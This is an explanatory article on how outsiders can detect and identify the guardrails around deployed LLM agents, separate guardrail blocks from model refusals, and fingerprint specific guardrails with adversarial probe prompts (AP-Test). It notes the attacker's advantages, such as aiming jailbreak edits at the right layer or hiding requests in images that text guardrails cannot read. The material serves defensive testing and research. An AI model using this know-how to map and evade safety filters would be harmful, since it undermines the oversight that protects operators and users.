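# Identifying the guardrails of deployed LLM agents from outside, and what an attacker gains by it

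## What a guardrail is and what an outsider can learn about it

A guardrail is a component, separate from a large language model, that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and, increasingly, around agents, which are language models that can also act by looking up records, running code, sending email or moving money. Operators seldom say which guardrail they use, and a user whose request fails usually sees only one polite sentence. But a person who can only send messages and read the replies can sometimes work out what produced that sentence. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, introduced AP-Test, a method that recognises a guardrail by the harmless texts it wrongly flags. They argue that an attacker who has recognised an open guardrail can study a copy of it at leisure. They also suggest that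 the guardrail's owner could use the method to check whether somebody is running it without permission.

### One request, four places to stop it

An online shop might have a support agent that can look up orders and pay refunds. A customer asks it to cancel an order and send the refund to a card that is not on the account. The request may be innocent (the old card expired) or fraudulent, and the agent can refuse it at four points.

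An input guardrail receives the customer's message first. If it flags the message, the agent sends a refusal, and the language model usually never receives the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, also describes running the two in parallel, which saves time but wastes the model's computation whenever the guardrail blocks a message.

A message that passes the guardrail goes to the language model, which has safety alignment, a trained tendency to decline harmful requests. The model may treat the request as fraud and decline it, which is a model refusal. A refusal that the guardrail causes is a block, and "refusal" on its own means either one.

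If the model goes along with the request, it proposes a tool call, here a structured command to the shop's payment system with an order number, an amount and a card. An action guardrail checks the call before it runs. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), the checker is a language model that receives the user's request, up to twenty earlier steps and the full arguments of the call, and returns either "allow" or "block". A block ends the whole run, and the system treats any checker failure, including a timeout or a malformed answer, as a block. The rule-based guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also send corrective feedback to the agent, which revises its plan and tries again, so a customer may never notice that a guardrail intervened. These guardrails block the call for good and alert a human only after the agent has used up its retries.

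Suppose the refund goes through and the model writes a confirmation that includes the full card number. An output guardrail checks the confirmation and can withhold it. If it does, the customer sees a refusal even though the money has already been sent.

Commercial platforms divide the path into more checkpoints than this. Microsoft offers four for agents on its Foundry cloud platform: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. A specification it published in June 2026 has eight, including one when the agent starts up and one when it shuts down, and its policies can allow, warn, deny or escalate. Many operators use far fewer. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a mid-2026 comparison run in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that some products screen only the input and others only the output. An outsider can see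 the effects of this choice. The model card for Meta's open guardrail *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that, in some internal tests, filtering inputs reduced the rate of safety violations more than filtering outputs did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

A guardrail and a safety-aligned model often refuse the same requests, so a count of refusals may not show which one refused. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put two guardrails in turn in front of the same model and sent 100 harmful requests through each setup. They counted 100 refusals with the first guardrail and 91 with the second. The first guardrail had blocked 99 of the requests. The second had blocked none, because the requests came in a form it could not read, and all 91 refusals came from the model. Zhang and colleagues could tell blocks from the model's own refusals because they ran the system themselves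 and knew the fixed sentence that replaces the model's answer when a request is blocked. An outsider does not have that sentence to check responses against.

### How a guardrail reaches its verdict

Most guardrails that researchers study are themselves language models. A developer trains an existing model further (fine-tunes it) on prompts and answers labeled for safety, so that it produces a safety label instead of a conversational reply. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has 12 billion parameters and generates "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Its fourteen categories range from violent crimes to false information about elections.

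Guardrails from different makers return their results in different formats. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns three judgements at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. An operator can count that label as unsafe, as *PGuard* (2026) does when it uses Qwen3Guard for comparison, or let such content through. The same guardrail can therefore be strict in one product and lenient in another. Users normally see only whether their request went through.

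A guardrail model can also be a small classifier, which labels text but cannot generate it. The Hugging Face record for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* describes one that detects jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its rules) and injections (instructions hidden in the model's input).

Rule-based filters use no model. They compare the text with a list of keywords or patterns, so the same text always gets the same verdict, and the verdict depends on the wording rather than the meaning. The system in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) uses such a filter as its first stage, followed by NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for building guardrails. The toolkit's default checks prompt a general language model to judge whether the text is acceptable. Each check is a complete model call, so a request that the input check blocks takes one call, and a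 request that passes takes three.

Any general model can serve as a guardrail if a developer writes the instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-support agent whose guardrail is a second agent told to detect requests for help with math homework. This kind of guardrail doesn't depend on safety training, and an outsider who has worked out what it flags may have to start again when the operator edits a sentence of the instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an intermediate approach, with two open models that OpenAI fine-tuned for safety classification but that take their policy from the developer at run time.

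Products often mix these types. For example, NVIDIA's guardrail for generated video combines a fine-tuned language model with a hand-made keyword list and other filters. A refusal from that system could result from a subtle point of meaning detected by the language model or from a single word on the keyword list.

*PGuard* distinguishes external guardrails, which run a separate safety model, from native ones, which take their signal from the internal activity of the model they protect. A native guardrail fits the definition less clearly. It does not exist apart from its model, so an outsider could not obtain it and study it separately.

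A guardrail that checks text is also a poor substitute for one that checks actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases a disk depends on the surrounding text, when what matters is that the erasure can't be undone.

### The open guardrails and how they are related

Makers start from existing models, so many guardrails have common ancestors. The most closely related are a guardrail and its derivative, which is made by training the first guardrail further. Aegis is the standard example. *ExpGuard* (2026) traces both versions of Aegis, Defensive and Permissive, to the original Llama Guard. NVIDIA adapted it using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. The model card, NVIDIA's *Aegis AI Content Safety LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0*, puts the training set at about 11,000 prompts and responses.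 NVIDIA's later guardrail is instead based on a general model from Meta, according to *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. *TRACE* (2026) lists the bases and training sets of several other guardrails.

| Guardrail | Maker | Trained from | Labelled examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama 2 7B | not given | *ExpGuard* |
| Aegis Defensive | NVIDIA | Llama Guard | about 11,000 | NVIDIA |
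| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | not given | *ExpGuard* |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 514,617 | NVIDIA, *TRACE* |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | not given | Meta |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | 10,500 | *TRACE* |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86,759 | *TRACE* |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 1.19 million | Qwen |

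Guardrails' names are a poor guide to how they are related. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 come from three different base models, and Aegis is more closely related to the first Llama Guard than Llama Guard 3 is. Nemotron Safety Guard and Llama Guard 3 come from two versions of the same Llama model, but neither was derived from the other. Guardrails can also share training data. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 partly on data from two Llama Guard 3 models, and PolyGuard, a guardrail for seventeen languages, builds on WildGuard's data, according to *Opir* (2026). Shared data might well lead two guardrails to make similar mistakes even when their weights are unrelated.

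It is hard to tell which of these are widely used in 2026 because operators do not announce their choice. The usual evidence is the download counter on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In September 2026 it showed 4,494,080 downloads for Prompt Guard 86M. The smallest Qwen3Guard had 1,334,225 in the month before June 2026, about seventeen times as many as Llama Guard 4 had in the month before May (76,428). Older guardrails were also downloaded many times. Yang and colleagues give 335,571 downloads for Llama Guard 3 in March 2025 and 1,021,359 for Aegis Permissive, which is one reason they count derivatives as part of the problem.

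Download counts don't measure deployment directly, however. An automated test may fetch the same model every night, while a company with millions of users needs to fetch it only once. Customers of a hosted copy, such as Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b*, need not download it at all. Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard all appear both in the comparison by Artificial Analysis and among the baselines of *PGuard*, from November 2026. This is some corroboration, but it shows which models researchers regard as current, not which ones shops and banks run. The safest reading is that Prompt Guard and Qwen3Guard are in heavy use somewhere, and that older models such as WildGuard remain plausible candidates.

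Many operators never choose an open guardrail, because their platform supplies one. On Foundry, Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to every model, and an agent uses its model's guardrail unless the developer assigns another. For models that Azure sells directly, only customers approved by Microsoft may turn off the content controls. Anyone who learns that a shop's agent runs on Foundry can therefore guess, before sending a message, that it has a guardrail and that Microsoft's classifiers flag the content.

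### Degrees of black-box access

Black-box access means being able to send queries and see responses, but not the weights, settings or architecture. Outsiders with this access can still be in very different positions.

The customer of the online shop has the weakest one. The customer sees that the agent refused and does not see why.

A developer who builds on the agent may see which layer refused. In OpenAI's developer kit, an input guardrail that blocks a request raises an error with its own name, so the developer can't mistake it for an answer from the model. Whether the customer finds out depends on the developer, whose application may show a distinct error message or the same apology for every failure.

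An outsider is in the strongest position when they can query the guardrail alone, without a language model behind it affecting the response. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier as a hosted service, and Cloudflare hosts Llama Guard 3. Anyone who downloads an open guardrail can also inspect its weights. However, the downloaded copy is only a candidate guardrail, meaning a known guardrail whose presence in the system is in question. Even if the operator uses it, they may have trained it further, changed its categories or set a different threshold. The outsider can learn about the deployed guardrail from the copy only to the extent that the two match, which identification has to establish.

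### Five kinds of knowledge

An outsider who probes the shop's agent might be after any of five things:

1. Presence: whether the agent has a guardrail at all.
2. Layer: which component refused a particular request.
3. Coverage: which kinds of content the guardrail flags.
4. Identity: which product the guardrail is, or which product it derives from.
5. Decisions: what the guardrail does with one particular input after another.

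The categories a guardrail covers are a clue to its identity, because makers draw their categories differently. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists four for ShieldGemma: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. Aegis has a category for profanity, while none of Llama Guard 4's fourteen categories is devoted to it. An agent that refuses messages merely because they contain swear words is therefore more likely to use Aegis than Llama Guard 4. This clue is weak, though, because the agent may equally have a list of forbidden words and no guardrail model.

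A guardrail's name does not determine its decisions either. Two companies can run the same product on the same model and refuse different messages, because they can configure it differently. Aegis accepts new categories in its instructions. On Foundry, developers set separate severity thresholds for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and an agent's settings fully override those of its underlying model.

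Someone can also copy a guardrail's behavior without learning its name, by collecting enough of its decisions and training a model, called a surrogate guardrail, to imitate them.

An outsider could conceivably identify a guardrail because guardrails disagree so much. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten public guardrails on the same 1,445 prompts, and their accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 85.3%. The Llama Guard models in the test let through 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones, whereas Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and one version of IBM's Granite Guardian each classified more than 80% of all prompts correctly. These figures depend partly on the test, which leans heavily on jailbreaks, and on the instructions Young wrote for each model. Llama Guard 4, which was not among the ten, caught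 69% of unsafe English answers on Meta's own test set. Still, with gaps this large, there are many prompts that one guardrail labels unsafe and another labels safe, and any of these prompts could help an outsider tell the two apart.

### One sentence, three causes

Suppose three online shops receive the refund request from before, and all three agents reply: "Sorry, I can't help with that."

In shop A, an input guardrail flags the message as fraud. Shop B has no guardrail; its model declines the request in the words that the operator's instructions prescribe for suspected fraud. In shop C, the model proposes the refund, but the action guardrail's checker times out and the system treats the timeout as a block.

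| What the outsider has | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | no cause visible | no cause visible | no cause visible |
| The layer that refused | an input guardrail exists and blocked this message | the model declined; a guardrail may or may not exist | an action guardrail exists and stopped the call |
| The guardrail alone | its verdict on this message and on any other | nothing to query | its verdict on the call, which may be "allow" |

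An outsider who sees only the refusal cannot even tell whether a guardrail is present. Any of the three shops could have given the same reply, and so could a fourth whose output guardrail had withheld the answer.

Knowing which layer refused the request helps less in shop B than it seems to. The outsider learns that the model declined, but the reply would look the same if a guardrail had examined the message and let it pass, so it is no evidence that shop B lacks one. In shop C, the same knowledge is likely to mislead. The outsider correctly learns that an action guardrail stopped the refund, and may conclude that it covers refunds to unfamiliar cards, but the guardrail stopped this refund without reaching a verdict on it. A second attempt on a quieter day might go through. An outsider who had taken the first refusal for a verdict would then have two observations that seem to contradict each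 other, although the guardrail reached a verdict only on the second attempt.

Direct access to the guardrail resolves this in shop C. In shop A, it lets the outsider study the guardrail's coverage and decisions by submitting as many messages as the service permits. It does not automatically reveal the guardrail's name. If the service returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the outsider still has to compare its decisions with those of known candidates. If it also returns the category code, much less comparison is needed, because the codes are specific to particular makers. For example, fraud is S2 in Llama Guard 4 and S16 in Nemotron Safety Guard v3.

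## Telling a guardrail's block from the model's own refusal

Shops A and B gave the customer the same sentence, but a guardrail blocked the message in shop A, while the model itself declined it in shop B. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) describe how an outsider can tell such cases apart by sending a system a few dozen messages and comparing the responses. They present it as the first method that detects a guardrail without prior knowledge of the guardrail or the system. Mindgard's article about the work, also titled *Behind the Refusal* (2026), explains the procedure and the experiments. Garraghan co-founded Mindgard, and Hackett is a researcher there. The company sells security testing for AI systems, so it gains if customers believe hidden guardrails are worth looking for.

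### Why the two look alike

Some systems report a block explicitly. Every response from a web service has a status code, which is 200 for success and 400 or higher for an error. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), which compares models' stated safety policies with their behavior, includes an example from Microsoft's Azure platform. A harmful request to OpenAI's o4-mini returned code 400 and a message that the prompt had triggered Azure's content management policy. Azure's filter had stopped the request before the model generated anything. The study labels this response a refusal, like the model's own, but notes that the filter caused it.

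A shop's customers may see none of this, because a shop that gets code 400 from Azure can show "Sorry, I can't help with that" and send code 200 from its own server. A guardrail that the shop runs itself can do the same. Visible errors therefore give only a minimum count of blocks. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models refuse harmful requests, 2% of responses were errors showing that a filter had blocked the request. Another 77% were messages that did not comply, and any block that arrived as ordinary text would be among them.

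Simple rules for sorting refusals fail on these cases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, attributes a refusal to the system if it is an error or an empty response, and to the model if words such as "sorry" or "I cannot" appear in the first 20 characters. This works as long as guardrails return errors. In shop A, it would attribute the guardrail's block to the model, because the guardrail's stock sentence begins with "Sorry".

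A model can also repeat a sentence word for word, so an outsider can just as easily make the opposite mistake and attribute the model's own refusal to a guardrail. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that some of the older models in its sample often refused in fairly formulaic language. Shop B's model repeats itself because the operator's instructions prescribe the words.

### What depends on the difference

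An attacker whose request fails will usually change it and try again, and the useful change depends on which layer stopped it. The attacker gets past a guardrail by finding text that a classifier mislabels, and past safety alignment by inducing the model itself to answer. Mindgard argues that an attacker who guesses wrong wastes queries adjusting the request against the wrong defense. Many researchers who develop attacks don't have this problem, because they can read the guardrail's verdict after each attempt. Mindgard also says that knowing the layer makes automated attacks more effective, but its reported results measure detection, not attack success.

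People who test a system on its owner's behalf also need to tell a guardrail's block from the model's refusal. Yang and colleagues point out that this distinction lets testers credit the right component when an attack fails. If a bank's agent declines everything a tester sends, but only because the model refuses each time, the guardrail could be misconfigured or switched off without anyone noticing until the bank replaces the model with a more compliant one.

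Whether the guardrail or the model refused also matters for harmless requests. A guardrail may block a request that the model would have answered safely, which *FreoStream* (2026) treats as a different problem from a model that refuses too much. Zhang and colleagues tested two guardrails on 100 harmless requests that earlier researchers had chosen because they look dangerous. WildGuard blocked 78 of them and Llama Guard 3 blocked 10. On ordinary harmless requests, the figures were 13 and 1. If the guardrail is causing the refusals that customers complain about, the operator could fix much of the problem by changing it.

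### From forty prompts to a fingerprint

The procedure starts with ten harmless prompts on varied subjects, which show how the system normally responds. The tester then sends three sets of ten malicious prompts, covering prompt injections, jailbreaks and toxic content. Hackett and Garraghan chose malicious prompts that should set off a guardrail while giving the model as little reason as possible to refuse on its own. A plainly criminal request might make either the guardrail or the model refuse, so the tester could not tell from a change in the responses which one was responsible.

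They compare the responses on three groups of signals. Each signal has at least one other possible cause, so no single one can establish whether a guardrail blocked the request or the model refused it.

| Signal | What a block can change | What else can cause the change |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP (the web protocol) | status code, headers, structure of the response | an unrelated error, such as a limit on the number of requests |
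| Wording | explicit mention of blocking, or one sentence that recurs | a model with formulaic refusals, or a script from the operator |
| Timing | total response time, estimated time per token (word fragment) | a model that gives a shorter answer |

With only ten prompts in a set, chance could produce some difference between the sets, so Hackett and Garraghan run a statistical test on each signal. For categorical signals, such as status codes, they use Fisher's exact test. Suppose a system returns an error for eight of ten jailbreaks and for none of the ten harmless prompts. If the errors were unrelated to content, they would be equally likely to fall on any eight of the twenty responses. All eight would fall on the jailbreaks only about once in 2,800 times, so chance is a poor explanation. If the system had returned an error for only two of the jailbreaks, the probability would be about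 one in four, which is very weak evidence that the errors depend on content.

For quantities such as response time, they use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every time *t*, the tester works out what share of the harmless prompts got a response within *t*, and what share of the malicious prompts did. The test uses the largest difference between the two shares:

D = max over *t* of |F_harmless(*t*) − F_malicious(*t*)|

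If eight of ten jailbreaks get a response within one second, but only one of ten harmless prompts does, the difference at one second is 0.7. With ten responses on each side, a D of 0.7 or more occurs by chance about once in 80 times. The test also detects changes in response times that leave the average the same.

The direction of a difference also matters, because more errors or faster responses on the malicious prompts may indicate a block, but fewer errors would not. A tester who checks many signals will eventually find a difference by chance, so the results need a correction for the number of tests. Hackett and Garraghan report differences with q < 0.001, where q is a significance level that includes this correction.

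Once the tests point to a guardrail, the tester records the combination of signals that came with its blocks, which Mindgard calls a fingerprint. For shop A, it might consist of code 200, the exact sentence "Sorry, I can't help with that" and an unusually fast response. The tester can then compare any later refusal with the fingerprint to decide whether the guardrail or the model produced it. The three malicious sets also show roughly what the guardrail covers. If the fingerprint appears on jailbreaks but not on toxic content, the system probably has a guardrail for jailbreaks only.

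This kind of fingerprint reflects how a system reports a block. Two systems that run different guardrails but show the same block message can have the same fingerprint, so identifying the guardrail product requires a different kind of probe.

### The experiment and its results

Hackett and Garraghan built 162 guarded test systems, one for each combination of nine guardrails, six blocking patterns and three language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). A blocking pattern is the form in which a block reaches the user, such as an error code or a stock apology. Unguarded systems served as controls. Each run used the 40 prompts described above. The method detected a guardrail in every guarded system and in none of the controls.

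Two simpler approaches did worse. HTTP signals alone gave 67% accuracy, because some blocking patterns left those signals unchanged. That accuracy is what one would expect if four of the six patterns changed the signals and two did not. A language-model judge given only the text of the responses reached 86%, but it also reported guardrails in 33% of the unguarded controls, probably because it misclassified some of the models' own refusals as blocks.

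Hackett and Garraghan then tried the stored fingerprints on 100 new prompts, to see whether they could separate blocks from model refusals. The average F1 score was 98%. F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of the refusals labeled as blocks that really were blocks, and recall is the share of real blocks that received that label. F1 is their harmonic mean, so a low value of either pulls it down:

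F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 50 of 100 refusals are blocks, and the method correctly labels 49 of them but mistakes one model refusal for a block, its precision, recall and F1 are all 98%.

However, F1 does not count correctly identified model refusals, so the score depends on the proportion of blocks to model refusals. If 96 of the 100 refusals were blocks, a method that called every refusal a block would also score 98%. Mindgard's article does not give the proportion, but it reports perfect separation for five of the nine guardrails, which that method could not achieve on any set that included model refusals. If the 98% is an average over the nine guardrails, the other four averaged about 95 or 96%.

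The method also identified the categories of content that the guardrails cover, and these broadly matched the vendors' descriptions. The one small exception was a classifier that its vendor describes as a prompt injection detector, which also gave a weak signal on jailbreaks. Mindgard attributes this to overlap between the two kinds of content, which seems right, since both often contain instructions to disregard earlier instructions.

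### How far the results carry

A detector that reported a guardrail everywhere would also find all 162. The 100% is therefore only as convincing as the evidence from the unguarded controls, and Mindgard's article does not give their number. One control for each language model would make three, and the judge's 33% would fit one mistake in three. If so, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because a method that raised a false alarm on half of all unguarded systems would still raise none on three controls in one experiment out of eight. More controls, or repeated runs on the same three, would strengthen the evidence, though repeated runs would still cover only three models.

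The controls may also not have been entirely unguarded. A company that hosts a model can run its own filter, which customers may not be able to remove. Zhang and colleagues found one on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models that Hackett and Garraghan used. Anthropic's filter returned empty responses to 82–93% of the prompts in one type of attack, whatever defense Zhang and colleagues had placed in front of the model. Hackett and Garraghan's 40 prompts may never have triggered it. But if a filter like this did respond in a control, a detector that correctly reported a guardrail there would be marked wrong.

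Every guardrail appeared with all six blocking patterns, so the patterns can't simply have been the vendors' defaults. Someone, most likely Hackett and Garraghan, attached them for the experiment. Operators do attach their own messages to guardrails, so this is realistic in principle, but these six may not resemble the messages operators actually use, and an operator who deliberately masks the signals would be a harder case. Reusing the same patterns also means that the 162 systems are not 162 independent trials, because once a method can recognise an apology, recognising the same apology from another guardrail is not much of a further test.

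Weak guardrails could be harder to find than these results suggest. In Young's test of ten public guardrails, the Llama Guard models caught at most 21.8% of harmful prompts. At that rate a guardrail blocks about two prompts in ten, which is too few to distinguish from chance by the Fisher calculation above. Hackett and Garraghan reduce this problem by choosing prompts that guardrails tend to catch, and it evidently did not arise with the nine they tested. A guardrail with unusual coverage is more likely to be missed. The homework guardrail in OpenAI's example would let all 30 malicious prompts through unless one happened to contain a math problem. A negative result therefore means that the tester found no guardrail against injections, jailbreaks or toxic content, and the system may still have one against something else.

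Shop B would be a tougher control than a plain model. If its operator tells the model to answer every abusive message with one fixed sentence, the wording signals will look much as they do behind a guardrail. Neither a scripted refusal nor a quiet block needs to change the status code or headers, so timing would be the only signal left.

### Why timing misleads

When an input guardrail blocks a message, the model doesn't generate an answer, so the refusal should arrive early. Mindgard found timing useful as supporting evidence but less reliable than HTTP and wording signals, because malicious prompts sometimes lead an unguarded model to give shorter answers, which also arrive early.

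The length of an answer can affect response time far more than a guardrail's check does. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes six seconds to write a helpful answer of 300 tokens, but less than half a second to write a refusal of 20 tokens. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents in commercial use, reports that nine checks in ten took less than 100 milliseconds at every load tested. An outsider who sees the response time fall from six seconds to half a second therefore learns mainly that the answer was short.

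Time per token is meant to correct for this. A stock sentence that no model wrote can appear almost at once, so its time per token should be lower than the model's usual time. But every response also includes delays that don't depend on its length, such as network latency. Half a second of such delay adds less than 2 milliseconds per token to a 300-token answer, but 25 milliseconds per token to a 20-token refusal. Short responses can therefore look slow per token even when no guardrail has intervened.

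An output guardrail cannot block anything until the model has produced at least part of its answer. Its refusals may therefore arrive as late as a full answer would, so a tester who looks only for faster responses would miss them.

Researchers who run the system can measure the delay much more directly. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which compares guardrails for agents that act in physical or simulated environments, divides the average running time of the guarded agent by that of the same agent without a guardrail. An outsider has no copy of the system without the guardrail. The harmless prompts are the nearest substitute, but they differ from the malicious ones in content as well as in whether the guardrail blocks them.

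### Counting blocks from inside

An operator doesn't need to make these inferences, and neither do researchers who run the whole system. *Persona Guardrail* records the decision, the policy version and the checking time for every interaction, so its operator can look up which requests it blocked. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model never receives a blocked request, so no response can be both a block and a model refusal. They count blocks by searching for the guardrail's fixed sentence, and they accept only exact matches because looser matching would also count some of the model's own refusals. A language-model judge then counts the refusals in the remaining responses.

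The guardrail's share of the refusals is the number of blocks divided by the total of blocks and model refusals. Zhang and colleagues measured this share for WildGuard in front of two open models, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, with 100 harmful requests in each test. It depended almost entirely on what WildGuard could read.

| What WildGuard reads | Blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guardrail's share |
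|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An attacker can produce the 0% result by putting the request somewhere a text guardrail doesn't check, such as an image. WildGuard also let every harmless image request through, so its verdict on images carried no information. The 41–45% result occurs when WildGuard reads a disguised request as it arrives. In that case, the model itself makes more than half of the refusals that a reader would credit to the guarded system.

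The 99% result arises when the experimenter gives the guardrail the original request from the test set but gives the model the disguised version. This cannot happen in a working product, where the guardrail never receives the original. Zhang and colleagues trace the mistake to evaluation code that stores only one version of each prompt, so a researcher can make it without noticing. The mistake greatly exaggerates the guardrail's benefit. WildGuard lowered the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, by 9–20 percentage points when it was given the disguised version and by 38–59 points when it was given the original. Zhang and colleagues also examined five other published code bases. The same mistake would have been easy to make in several of them, but they found no published result that it had inflated.

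### What the total conceals

The total refusal rate combines the guardrail's blocks with the model's own refusals, and the model can refuse requests that the guardrail misses. In Zhang and colleagues' detailed counts for undisguised requests, two systems look identical by this measure.

| Guardrail and form of request | Model | Blocks | Model refusals | Total | Attack success without and with the guardrail |
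|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, text | Pixtral 12B | 81 | 10 | 91 | 45% → 9% |
| WildGuard, image | InternVL3 8B | 0 | 91 | 91 | 8% → 7% |
| WildGuard, image | Pixtral 12B | 0 | 36 | 36 | 60% → 59% |
| Llama Guard 3, text | InternVL3 8B | 81 | 15 | 96 | 5% → 5% |

The systems in the top two rows each refused 91 of 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 made 81 of the refusals in one, and WildGuard made none in the other. WildGuard cannot see the requests, so that system depends on its model to refuse them. When the more compliant Pixtral replaces InternVL3, refusals fall from 91 to 36, and more than half of the requests get a harmful answer.

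Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that papers publish only the total of guardrail blocks and model refusals. *UniSAFE* separates errors from written refusals, and *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* reports how often the guardrail never intervenes in an unsafe task. But Zhang and colleagues are right that the people who run the system can separate the two most easily. Hackett and Garraghan had to develop a method to do it from outside, and their method makes some errors.

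Even an exact count of blocks doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevents, as the bottom row of the table shows. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests to InternVL3, but the attack success rate was 5% with or without it, because the model would have refused nearly all of those requests anyway. An outsider who correctly recognised all 81 blocks might therefore wrongly credit the guardrail with most of the protection.

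## Probe prompts that only one guardrail flags

An outsider who knows that a guardrail blocked a message still doesn't know which product it is. AP-Test, which Yang and colleagues first posted in February 2025, tests for one candidate guardrail at a time. The tester downloads the candidate and builds 50 harmless texts, called guard-specific probes, that the candidate wrongly flags but other guardrails should let pass. The tester then sends the probes to the system and counts the refusals. If the system refuses about as many probes as the candidate flags, Yang and colleagues conclude that it runs the candidate or a derivative.

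### Why methods for language models do not carry over

The idea comes from work on identifying language models, whose owners may want to know whether somebody is running them in breach of their license. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) ask the suspect model for a random number and add a string of odd-looking text. They tuned the string on their own copy of the model they are looking for, to make that model return one number chosen in advance. An unrelated model would pick a given four-digit number about once in 10,000 tries. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-chat returned the chosen number 95.2% of the time, and the false positive rate was 0.2%.

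*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 common-sense questions instead. For each question, it tunes a prefix until the original model gives a particular wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. Models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B by Meta or other developers gave the chosen wrong answer to 18–58% of the questions, compared with at most 4% for unrelated models.

Yang and colleagues give four reasons why the same approach doesn't work on guardrails, even though these are often fine-tuned language models.

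A guardrail's verdict is usually only "safe" or "unsafe", so two unrelated guardrails can easily agree. Such a verdict carries at most one bit of information, compared with up to 13 for a four-digit number. Fifty verdicts would more than make up the difference if the agreements were independent. But a guardrail that tends to flag odd-looking text may flag all fifty probes for the same reason, so the tester has to build probes that other guardrails accept.

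The outsider also doesn't see the guardrail's verdict, only a refusal that the model or another guardrail could equally have caused. TRAP largely avoids this problem because its signal is a four-digit number, which is easy to distinguish from a refusal.

Position is another obstacle. To reach an output guardrail, the tester must somehow get the probe into the model's answer.

Finally, Yang and colleagues object that the earlier methods choose their thresholds by testing a set of other language models. This is fair to ProFLingo, in which Jin and colleagues judge a suspect by whether it gives many more of the wrong answers than unrelated models do, and call a definitive threshold "impractical". It is less fair to TRAP, because the tester only checks whether a reply contains the chosen number and can calculate the rate of lucky guesses beforehand.

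### The three terms of the objective

Each AP-Test probe consists of an ordinary question with a 32-token prefix in front of it. Yang and colleagues took their 50 questions from ProFLingo. A program repeatedly changes tokens in the prefix, using the candidate's own gradients to estimate which changes will help. This requires the candidate's weights, so the method can only test for guardrails that the tester can download. The program tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

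L = L1 + αL2 + βL3

Let p be the probability that the candidate gives to the label "unsafe", q the probability it gives to "safe", and s a risk score between 0 and 1 from a separate safety scorer. The three terms are then:

- L1 = −log p, which falls as the candidate becomes more certain that the text is unsafe.
- L2 = log q, which falls as the candidate becomes less willing to call the text safe.
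- L3 = −log(1 − s), which falls as the safety scorer finds the text more harmless.

L1 and L2 serve nearly the same purpose. If the candidate has only two labels, q is 1 − p, so both terms fall whenever p rises. L1's influence is strongest when p is small, and L2's when p is close to 1. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.01, and at that weight L2 has more influence than L1 only once p exceeds 99%, when the candidate is already flagging the text.

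L2 should therefore have little effect. Yang and colleagues report that it raised the refusal rate of a system with Llama Guard 3 from 0.72 to 0.84 on probes for that guardrail. If they used the usual 50 probes, that is six more refusals, which could well be chance. In another of their experiments, the standard settings, which include L2, gave a refusal rate of only 0.66.

L3 has a much larger weight, with β at 1,000. A risk score of 0.001 adds about 1 to the total, as much as L1 adds when the candidate gives "unsafe" a probability of 37%. The program therefore favors prompts that keep the scorer's risk estimate close to zero, even if the candidate is much less certain that they are unsafe.

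The safety scorer is a proxy for every other guardrail and for the model's safety alignment, but it may be too narrow for that role. According to the code page, TrustAIRLab's *AP-Test* (2026), it is a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, trained to recognise hate speech. WildGuard can flag a text as a jailbreak even if it contains no hate speech.

Gubri and colleagues suggested a more direct approach for language models, tuning the text against the target and several non-target models at once. A tester could do the same with rival guardrails, but this would take more computation, and the probes might go unflagged only by the rivals used in tuning. A single small scorer needs less computation, but it doesn't guarantee that any rival will leave the probes unflagged.

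### Reaching the input and the output guardrail

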